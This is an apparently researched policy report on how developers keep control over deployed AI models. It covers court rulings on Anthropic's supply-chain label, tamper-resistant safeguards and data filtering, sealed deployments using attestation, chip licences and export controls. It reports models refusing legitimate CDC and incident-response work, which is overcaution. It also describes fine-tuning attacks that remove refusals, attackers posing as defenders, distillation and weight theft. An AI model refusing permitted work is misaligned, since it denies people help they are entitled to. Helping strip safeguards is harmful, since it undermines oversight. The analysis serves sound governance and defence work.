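In a parallel case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found on 27 August that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to deployed models (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The company cannot read the department's prompts, alter an installed copy or shut one down. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The ban on the two uses was only contractual, and there was no technical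 means of enforcing it.

The order also says that Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. Anthropic therefore needs the customer's cooperation to correct the model, as it would with a sealed machine.

During the case, the government changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates, and the government argued in later filings that a new version might be "poisoned". The court found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning sabotage. It concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

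On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result under a different law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Its reasoning did not depend on a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting that concern aside because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Katsas later wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

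The majority also pointed to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

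The courts disagreed about the law, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic had no power over the copy already installed, but it did over the next one, which the department would want because models improve so quickly. A recipient remains dependent on the developer, wherever the weights are, unless it is content with an old version.

The dispute also makes the department's choice of arrangement look odd. The department said it feared a supplier that could change a model's behaviour during an operation. By OpenAI's account, it had just agreed to let OpenAI run and update the classifiers around its model, which brings OpenAI closer to being able to do this than Anthropic was. The department seems to have objected mainly to Anthropic's terms and, if the California court is right, to Anthropic's criticism.

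### Restraint built into the weights

Once a developer has released a model's weights, only safeguards built into those weights can still affect what a copy will do. Training a model to refuse usually teaches it not to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, often with far less work than the original safety training took. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive further training.

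One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. They ran a quick search for listed terms to find suspect documents, then used a classifier to select which of these to remove. They tested the models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so nobody had to produce real instructions for a weapon.

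The filtered models did badly on these questions but about as well as the other models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training.

That is a strong result compared with earlier safeguards, but the attacks needed little computing power. By the 6ND formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 12 hours on one H100 at 30 per cent of its peak. A government could afford thousands of times more computing power, although it would need suitable text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example with a search tool. Filtering therefore gives less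 protection when the information is easy to find elsewhere.

Filters also make mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from the few documents they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a training method that steers what the model learns from flagged documents into a reserved group of weights, which the developer can delete before release. They tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

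Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguard hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a training method that simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that these attempts would fail. In the paper's tests, the model withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined this and a similar method and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail.

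Filtering looks more promising, because fine-tuning then has to teach the model things it never learned. But it works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant, but it can't easily remove the ability to hack, because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The developer also has to choose what to leave out before training begins, so filtering can't remove any dangers it discovers only after release.

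### The case against developer control

A developer that watches for hackers also collects information about its other customers. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because it could examine how customers were using Claude, including those doing nothing wrong. Outside parties can obtain stored conversations, as happened to OpenAI in its copyright case. The monitor in Claude Gov does not send its risk scores to Anthropic. This protects the customer's secrets, but Anthropic can then investigate misuse only with the customer's permission, even if the customer is responsible for it.

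Developer control also gives a few companies power over what others may do. Michael described Anthropic's two restrictions as an "operational veto" over the armed forces. He also said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still rather have an elected government than a company decide such questions.

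Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the company was not second-guessing military decisions. He said it knew how its models fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. This is a good argument for letting a supplier state the limits of its product and decline to sell it for some uses, but a weaker one for letting it supervise every use after the sale. The department could also choose another supplier, as the California court noted, though few companies make models of this quality. Anyone who can put pressure on a host can also use the host's power, including a government that orders it to cut off foreign users.

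Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Questions about disease that would be alarming from an anonymous user may be routine at a public health agency. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the court found nothing to suggest malice or negligence.

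Hugging Face ran into the same difficulty after its breach. Its security team had contained the intrusion and wanted to analyse the logs, which were full of malicious commands. Hosted models refused to help, so the team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. OpenMined's account is based on Hugging Face's own disclosure and agrees with RedMonk's analysis, so the central claim is probably sound. OpenMined doesn't say which providers refused. It also promotes its own technology as an answer to the problem, which gives it a reason to make the failure look instructive.

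The opposite failure had occurred ten months earlier, when GTG-1002's operators pretended to be defenders and Claude helped them. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff, who really were defenders. In both cases, the safeguards relied mainly on the text of the request, which can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from someone repairing the damage. Stricter safeguards would stop more attackers who pose as defenders, but would also hinder more real defenders.

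OpenMined suggests that Hugging Face could have proved its identity and the source of the logs, so a provider could make a narrow exception. Such a check might also have exposed as false the GTG-1002 operators' claim to work for a security company. But the provider would have to decide in advance whose proof to accept, and a small company without the right credentials might still have to wait during an attack. With a model on its own server, Hugging Face could start reading the logs without asking anyone.

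## Technical locks on weights held on someone else's hardware

A developer that installs a closed model in a customer's building has to put the weights on a machine it doesn't own. Encryption protects the file on a disk or in transit, but the chip has to multiply the user's input by the actual weights, so the machine must hold them decrypted during inference. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large language models. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything in memory, and could copy the decrypted weights and run them without the developer's restrictions. A lock therefore has to hide the weights from the machine's owner while the machine is using them.

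### How a sealed deployment works

The usual lock relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the rest of the machine can't read or change. Chip makers sell this technology as confidential computing. The process Nvidia describes for sealing a model has roughly these steps:

1. At the factory, the chip maker builds a secret key into each chip.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The recipient can store it and back it up, but can't read it.
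3. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed. The protected area then computes a hash of the software it is about to run.
4. A key broker, a program that the developer controls, sends the machine a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the hash, which is the attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
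5. The broker checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected area can open.
6. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model. Prompts go in and answers come out, while the operating system outside handles only encrypted data.

If the recipient changes even one line of the software, the hash no longer matches and the broker withholds the key. The developer can therefore add classifiers that the recipient can't remove. The developer can also withdraw the model by refusing the key the next time the machine starts. A site with no outside connection needs a broker on its own premises, so the developer can't withdraw the model there unless it gives the key an expiry date.

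Companies already sell such systems. Google offers its closed Gemini models on Nvidia Blackwell chips at customers' own sites. Nvidia says the seal keeps the customer's prompts private and protects the model from copying and tampering. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* mentions a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok.

Sealing a model slows it only slightly. Nvidia reports up to 98 per cent of normal performance, though this is the seller's own best figure. The number of chips that could be sealed together used to be a tighter limit. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that protected areas on AI chips could not yet span several chips, but Nvidia describes protection across eight Blackwell chips and now advertises it for a rack of 72 of its newer Rubin chips. One sealed server can therefore hold a model as large as Kimi K3, which ran on eight Blackwell chips.

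### What attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash. If that software also checks the hash of the weights, the attestation covers them too. A hosted service could use the same method to show customers which model is answering them.

Attestation doesn't show whether the approved software has faults, since a program with a security hole still has a valid hash. It also doesn't show who is using the model or what happens to the answers, so a sealed model that writes reminders for a clinic produces the same attestation as one that writes fraudulent invoices. Classifiers inside the seal can look for fraud in the text, but the developer can't compare suspicious activity across customers the way Anthropic could when it investigated GTG-1002.

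The seal also does little to prevent distillation, since the recipient still gets the model's answers. A server that generates 2,600 tokens a second, the rate estimated earlier for gpt-oss-120b with 64 users, can produce a billion tokens of training text in about four and a half days. The developer can forbid this use in the contract or limit the number of answers, but a tight limit makes the product less useful.

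### When the recipient has physical access

Confidential computing on AI chips was made for cloud data centres, where customers share machines and want protection from each other and from the cloud company. In a sealed deployment, whoever might steal the weights may own the building and so have physical access to the hardware. Researchers with that access have defeated some protected areas.

Chip makers mainly respond that the technology is not meant to stop such attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable when a cloud company guards the hardware and has a reputation to protect. It is much less reassuring to a developer when the recipient controls the premises, and chip makers market the technology for that use too. The draft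 also notes that Blackwell's protection depends partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a weakness in either chip can expose the weights.

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. For companies and criminals, breaking it should cost more than complying. For states, it is enough that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, because even a state can't take apart thousands of chips one by one. This argument works for locks that limit what a chip can do, since breaking one affects only that chip. It works less well for secret weights, because a thief who breaks into one machine can make unlimited copies, and an inspector who finds the traces later can't get the copies back.

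### Locks on the chip itself

A sealed deployment has no effect on open weights, which anyone can run without a key. Several proposals would lock the chip instead, so that the restrictions apply to every model it runs.

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. A companion paper from September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), rates 20 mechanisms for inference. Both use four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The April ratings reflect the most advanced version of each mechanism in published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. For the September ratings, Ansari also checked which features Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. *Beyond Training* defines near-term as two to three years away and requires R&D as five to ten.

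A second person independently rated seven of the September mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second rater was one grade more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few items, both figures are very uncertain, and the ratings are best read as one researcher's informed judgement.

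| Mechanism | What it would control or show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Which model and software produced an answer | Near-term (September) |
| Attestation of AI workloads for a regulator | What a developer's chips computed | Requires R&D (April) |
| Renewable licence with an off-switch | Whether a chip works | Requires R&D (April) |
| Location from signal delay, in software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term (April) |
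| Location in tamper-resistant hardware | The same, against a more determined owner | Requires R&D (April) |
| Rule-enforcing processor | Which computations a chip may perform | Requires R&D (April) |
| Joint approval by several parties | Whether a large training run may start | Speculative (April) |

Attestation has separate ratings for training and inference because a regulator may need evidence about a training run on thousands of chips, while attesting inference often involves only one server. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to attested inference is that providers don't offer it yet. Google and Amazon have protected areas in their clouds but don't extend them to their hosted model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document confidential inference. Apple, which was not among the four companies he examined, already uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute.

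Fifteen of the 20 inference mechanisms build on technology that providers already use. But Ansari rates none of them adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. A foreign ministry with a sealed machine on its premises could be such a deployer.

#### Licences

A licensed chip has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. The owner has to obtain a new licence, signed with the issuing authority's secret key, before the allowance runs out. A design by Petrie, which Ansari reviews, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a circuit the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use only half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for the necessary protection against physical attacks.

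RAND has described an alternative that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its computing performance. This would almost rule out training a large model, since the two-month run estimated earlier for Apertus on 4,096 H100s would take nearly 17 years. Inference is harder to stop this way. When gpt-oss-120b writes for one user, it uses only about a thousandth of an H100's peak arithmetic, so if the limit slowed the arithmetic but not the memory, the model could keep writing at full speed on an unlicensed chip. A licence meant to stop the misuse of finished weights would have to restrict memory as well, or shut the chip down.

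Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, licensed chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Chips already in use would not have the lock.

#### Location

To prove its location, a chip answers a coded challenge from a server at a known place, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets its reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in California, because a signal would need at least 60 milliseconds to get there and back. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer as long as the secret key is still inside the chip.

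London, Warsaw and Rome are all within 1,500 kilometres of Frankfurt, so it takes several servers to narrow a chip's location to one country. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years, and that chips such as the H100 could take part with new software. This makes location checks the most practical of the three proposals, but they reveal the least about how a chip is used, since a chip in Frankfurt can answer questions from anywhere. Hosted services already let customers choose a region. Ansari notes that their records show where a provider routed a request but don't prove which chip processed it.

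#### Rules

The most ambitious proposal puts a second processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip to check all instructions and data going in and out. This processor could count FLOP, compare training data with approved hashes, or block a computation that breaks an agreed rule. Two governments might agree, for example, that certain chips may run any model but may not train one beyond a set number of FLOP. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secrets and could disable the chip permanently.

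According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simple rules. Nobody has yet published how much the checks would slow the chip. The hardware can enforce only rules that a processor can calculate. It can apply a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP exactly but has no comparable way to determine whether an answer will help someone commit fraud.

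### RAND's security levels

How much a lock has to withstand depends on who wants the weights. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights and listed the minimum measures a system would need for each.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
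| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, restricted software interfaces, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

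Storing weights on a phone fails SL2, because that level keeps weights off local devices. On a strict reading, even SL1 calls for weights to be in a cloud provider's data centre. This matters little for most models that run on phones, which are small and so not worth much to a thief, but a developer can't expect to keep a model secret after sending it to millions of phones.

A company server room can reach SL2 if the company guards it, logs visitors, encrypts the weights and limits who can use the machine. SL3 is much harder because it requires regular searches for unauthorised devices, an insider threat programme and attack exercises by an elite outside team. A bank might have all this, but a typical hospital would not. SL3 is also supposed to stop insiders, which for the developer include the recipient's own administrators.

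An overseas data centre run by the developer or a large cloud company can reach SL3 about as well as one at home, because none of the measures SL3 requires depends on distance. The host country matters more at SL4, because its intelligence service may be among the attackers and may have a legal right to enter the building. Confidential computing helps, but it doesn't reliably protect the weights from someone who can take the machine away.

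SL4's limits on output are useful at any site. Text is about 4 bytes per token, so a server writing 2,600 tokens a second needs to send only about 10 kilobytes a second. If hardware capped it at that rate, stealing gpt-oss-120b's 65 gigabytes through that connection would take 75 days, and stealing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take five years. The cap wouldn't stop a thief from carrying out the disks, or a recipient from training a student model on the answers.

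RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft covers development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, so a machine that serves customers over the internet could not be on that network. Los Alamos presumably has some of the protection SL5 requires, because its network is classified. But the laboratory provides that protection itself, so OpenAI has to trust the laboratory.

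Each additional site also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. If each of 20 sites had an independent 2 per cent risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 33 per cent. RAND points out that strong security around most copies is of little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

The draft is the clearest indication of what developers might require of foreign sites, since it would apply the same rules to every site on the network, wherever it is. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but that doesn't amount to an endorsement, and the draft binds neither company. Nvidia sells an option for running models on other companies' hardware in which the developer operates and verifies the machines itself and doesn't have to trust their owner.

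### A switch over the recipient

A lock that can stop a recipient from misusing a model can also block legitimate use, and whoever issues the keys or licences decides which uses to allow. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown of chips, ahead of any technical difficulty, because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everyone who buys their hardware. Even the designers of the rule-enforcing processor think fully automatic checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as a violation of their sovereignty.

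The objection is weaker for a sealed model than for a licensed chip. The developer of a hosted model can already cut off access, so a customer that moves to a sealed copy loses no independence and gains some privacy. If the developer withholds the key, the customer can run an open-weight model on the same machine. Without a seal, many developers would probably not let their best models leave their own servers.

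A licensed chip offers no such alternative, because the licence applies to every model run on it. If the chips in Alps needed American licences, the United States could stop Switzerland from running Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained. Installed chips would no longer keep working after a break with their foreign supplier. The US defence department feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. That fear turned out to be unfounded, but it would be justified with a licensed chip.

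Longer licences give the supplier less power over the recipient, but they also weaken the lock. If a supplier refuses to renew a 90-day licence, the recipient has up to 90 days to find other hardware, and a recipient that misuses its chips can continue for just as long. A one-day licence stops misuse quickly but could shut down a hospital's system overnight.

Some proposals would instead require a majority of several governments to approve a licence, so that no single country could cut off a rival, though a country could still be outvoted. Nobody has built such a system, and its designers would have to decide who the members are and what happens when one doesn't respond.

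Recipients may more readily accept hardware that only reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states involved and can't shut down a reactor remotely. A chip that proved its location or revealed tampering could work similarly, leaving governments to decide how to respond to a violation. That would be too slow to stop a hacker during an attack, but it would give a ministry time to dispute the evidence before losing its model.

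## How governments control chips, weights and access across borders

Most of the locks proposed for chips are years away, but governments already control which goods and information may leave their territory. These controls fit AI training badly, as a trip by four Chinese engineers showed in March 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that they flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, with advanced Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. The engineers copied their data onto the servers, trained a model and took several hundred gigabytes of data home, including the model's weights.

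The Journal reported that the training data came to 80 terabytes. Other outlets took this as the capacity of each drive and multiplied it by 60 drives to get 4.8 petabytes. A total of 80 terabytes is far more plausible, because the largest hard drives on sale in 2025 held less than half that. At one gigabit per second, 80 terabytes take more than a week to send, so the engineers had a practical reason to fly the data out. They could have sent the weights home over an office connection, because 300 gigabytes take 40 minutes at the same speed.

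Larger companies also trained abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It also cites a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. As reported, his claim could mean either that the companies rented the chips abroad or that they smuggled them into China.

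Renting was possible because export law mostly deals with items that cross borders. National Law Review (2026) explains that a US rule of October 2023 restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the biggest importers of advanced chips.

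A government can restrict chips, weights, the use of a hosted model, and remote access to chips. The United States has tried restricting all four.

| What the state restricts | American measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences since October 2022 | Renting the same chips abroad |
| Weights | A control on the largest closed models, issued in January 2025 and never enforced; a condition on some chip licences since January 2026 | Open weights, and most models trained outside the United States |
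| Use of a hosted model | Letters of June 2026 about two Anthropic models | Any weights that users already have |
| Remote access to chips | The Remote Access rule of November 2026 | Smaller rentals, data centres in the United States, and Chinese-made chips |

### Chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American licensing system. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence to go to China.

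BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832.

Until January 2026, BIS refused nearly all applications to sell advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits. It has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40 per cent faster, which helps most with inference. The seller has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and the total computing power of the chips it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has sold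 for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test each shipment.

This more lenient policy applied only to chips going to China or Macau. A Chinese company buying H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal. BIS repeated in May 2026 that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). It was therefore harder for a Chinese company to buy chips for use abroad than for use at home, but renting them abroad still seemed to need no licence.

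The policy currently has little effect. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Nvidia is "no longer shipping" H200s to China, even though the US government had approved some sales.

Chips are the easiest of the four to control because they are physical objects that few companies make. Officials can count them, and location checks like those Ansari reviews could one day show where they ended up. But export controls work slowly because chips already in a country keep running for years. The controls also can't separate training from inference, because the same chip does both.

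### Weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first American export control on model weights. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule added weights to the list of controlled goods under ECCN 4E091. Sending the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more abroad would have required a licence, unless the weights were already published.

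That threshold is about 16 times the training compute of the larger Apertus model, which the exemption would have covered anyway. OpenAI needed between 0.9 and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and time used and assuming the chips ran at 30 per cent of peak speed. The control was therefore aimed at the few largest closed models.

The developers of such models already had good commercial reasons to keep the weights secret, so the control would have mattered more when they wanted to move weights themselves. Copying a model from California to a server in Frankfurt, for example, counts as an export even if the developer owns the server and nobody else can use it. Under an exception, trusted companies in 18 allied countries and territories would not have needed individual licences. The list included Germany but not Switzerland, so moving weights to a data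 centre in Zurich would have required more paperwork than moving them to one in Frankfurt, even if the same company controlled the model in both places.

The rule would not have affected the model trained in Malaysia. If each of the 300 servers held eight H100s, they would have needed more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 per cent of peak performance.

No developer ever had to comply. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The entry for weights remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed it through the Remote Access rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes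 that BIS also removed a related provision for weights produced abroad. The United States therefore gave up its general control over weights in the same rule that tightened control over rented chips.

#### The condition on H200 licences

The H200 policy of January 2026 keeps a narrower restriction on weights, which applies when a chip's recipient or end user sells computing time to others. Before selling the chips, the exporter must verify that neither this company nor any customer renting the chips will pass on weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The company must also keep military and other barred users from remotely using any algorithm trained on the chips.

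This condition covers models of any size, and on a plain reading it covers fine-tuned weights too. It does not cover weights that are only run on the chips. A cloud company in Shanghai could run a model on H200s and share its weights freely, as long as nobody had trained them on those chips. The condition also doesn't apply to a company that keeps its H200s for its own use. If Moonshot bought the chips and rented none out, the condition would not restrict what it did with a model it trained on them.

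Publishing a model would seem to break the promise, because the developer can't name everyone who will download it. BIS doesn't address open weights in the text, so a Chinese customer that planned to publish would probably want a written answer from BIS first. If weights leaked, BIS could refuse the next licence or investigate the exporter, but it could not get the weights back.

### Use of a hosted model

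In June 2026, the US government sent letters that suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Such an order can take effect almost immediately because the company hosting the model can block users, and officials don't have to find chips or delete files. The order also works wherever the host keeps its servers, so a German company whose requests never leave Frankfurt can lose access to a hosted American model as quickly as one whose requests go to the US.

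Such an order can't stop copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded, and it may not stop a sealed copy on a machine without an outside connection.

Suspending access affects hospitals and software companies as well as hackers, and it gives foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. It also can't take back the answers users have already received, which a developer can use to train a student model. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). At 500 tokens per answer, that would be about 100 billion tokens of training text. The same article reports that Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance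 to distillation.

### Remote access to chips

The Remote Access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule concerns data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips these companies can use. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre, knowing that it exceeds or will exceed the limit, needs a licence.

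| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

National Law Review estimated these counts from the chips' published speeds. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence, more than twice the limit. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, their total would have been more than three times the limit.

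The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, and a digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

The limit also applies to chips that a data centre already owns. If the data centre starts renting more of them to Chinese customers and passes the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips don't move. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers have to warn buyers about this.

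The seller also has to find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't supply this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A Chinese company therefore can't get around the controls through a subsidiary in Singapore if the checks uncover who owns it.

The chip rule also covers intermediaries, so it can restrict the use of hosted models. Its preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, includes a data centre customer from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a Singaporean firm rented 1,000 H100s to run a model for Chinese clients, the data centre might need a licence.

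The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exception excludes any system that generates new content, so a chatbot doesn't qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

The limit also doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese developer could in theory rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without triggering this rule. American officials could find out about such a rental more easily and have other laws they could use to stop it, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

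Besides limiting rentals, the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will send them on to China. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. American cloud companies can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than their local competitors, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries that require a licence, with an exception for approved companies.

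#### What 758 H100s can train

At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s have a combined peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days:

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

Forty per cent is optimistic. At 30 per cent, the total falls from 2.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but both totals are within the range estimated earlier for gpt-oss-120b, 1.1 to 2.6 × 10²⁴. By the 6ND formula, the higher total would train a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active weights on 23 trillion tokens. A Chinese company that stays just under the limit can therefore still train a useful model abroad in about three months.

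It can also train for longer, because the rule limits the number of chips, not the total computation. Training Apertus would take eight months at the same speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years, so the limit is a serious obstacle only for the largest models.

These figures depend on the chip and the precision used for training. TPP is based on whichever precision gives a chip its highest score. For the B300, that is 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference. At 16 bits, the B300 is no faster than the B200, so a customer that rents B300s up to the limit gets only about two thirds as much 16-bit training as one that rents B200s. With H100s, a developer that can train at 8 bits gets up to twice the number of operations in the calculation above, although each is less precise.

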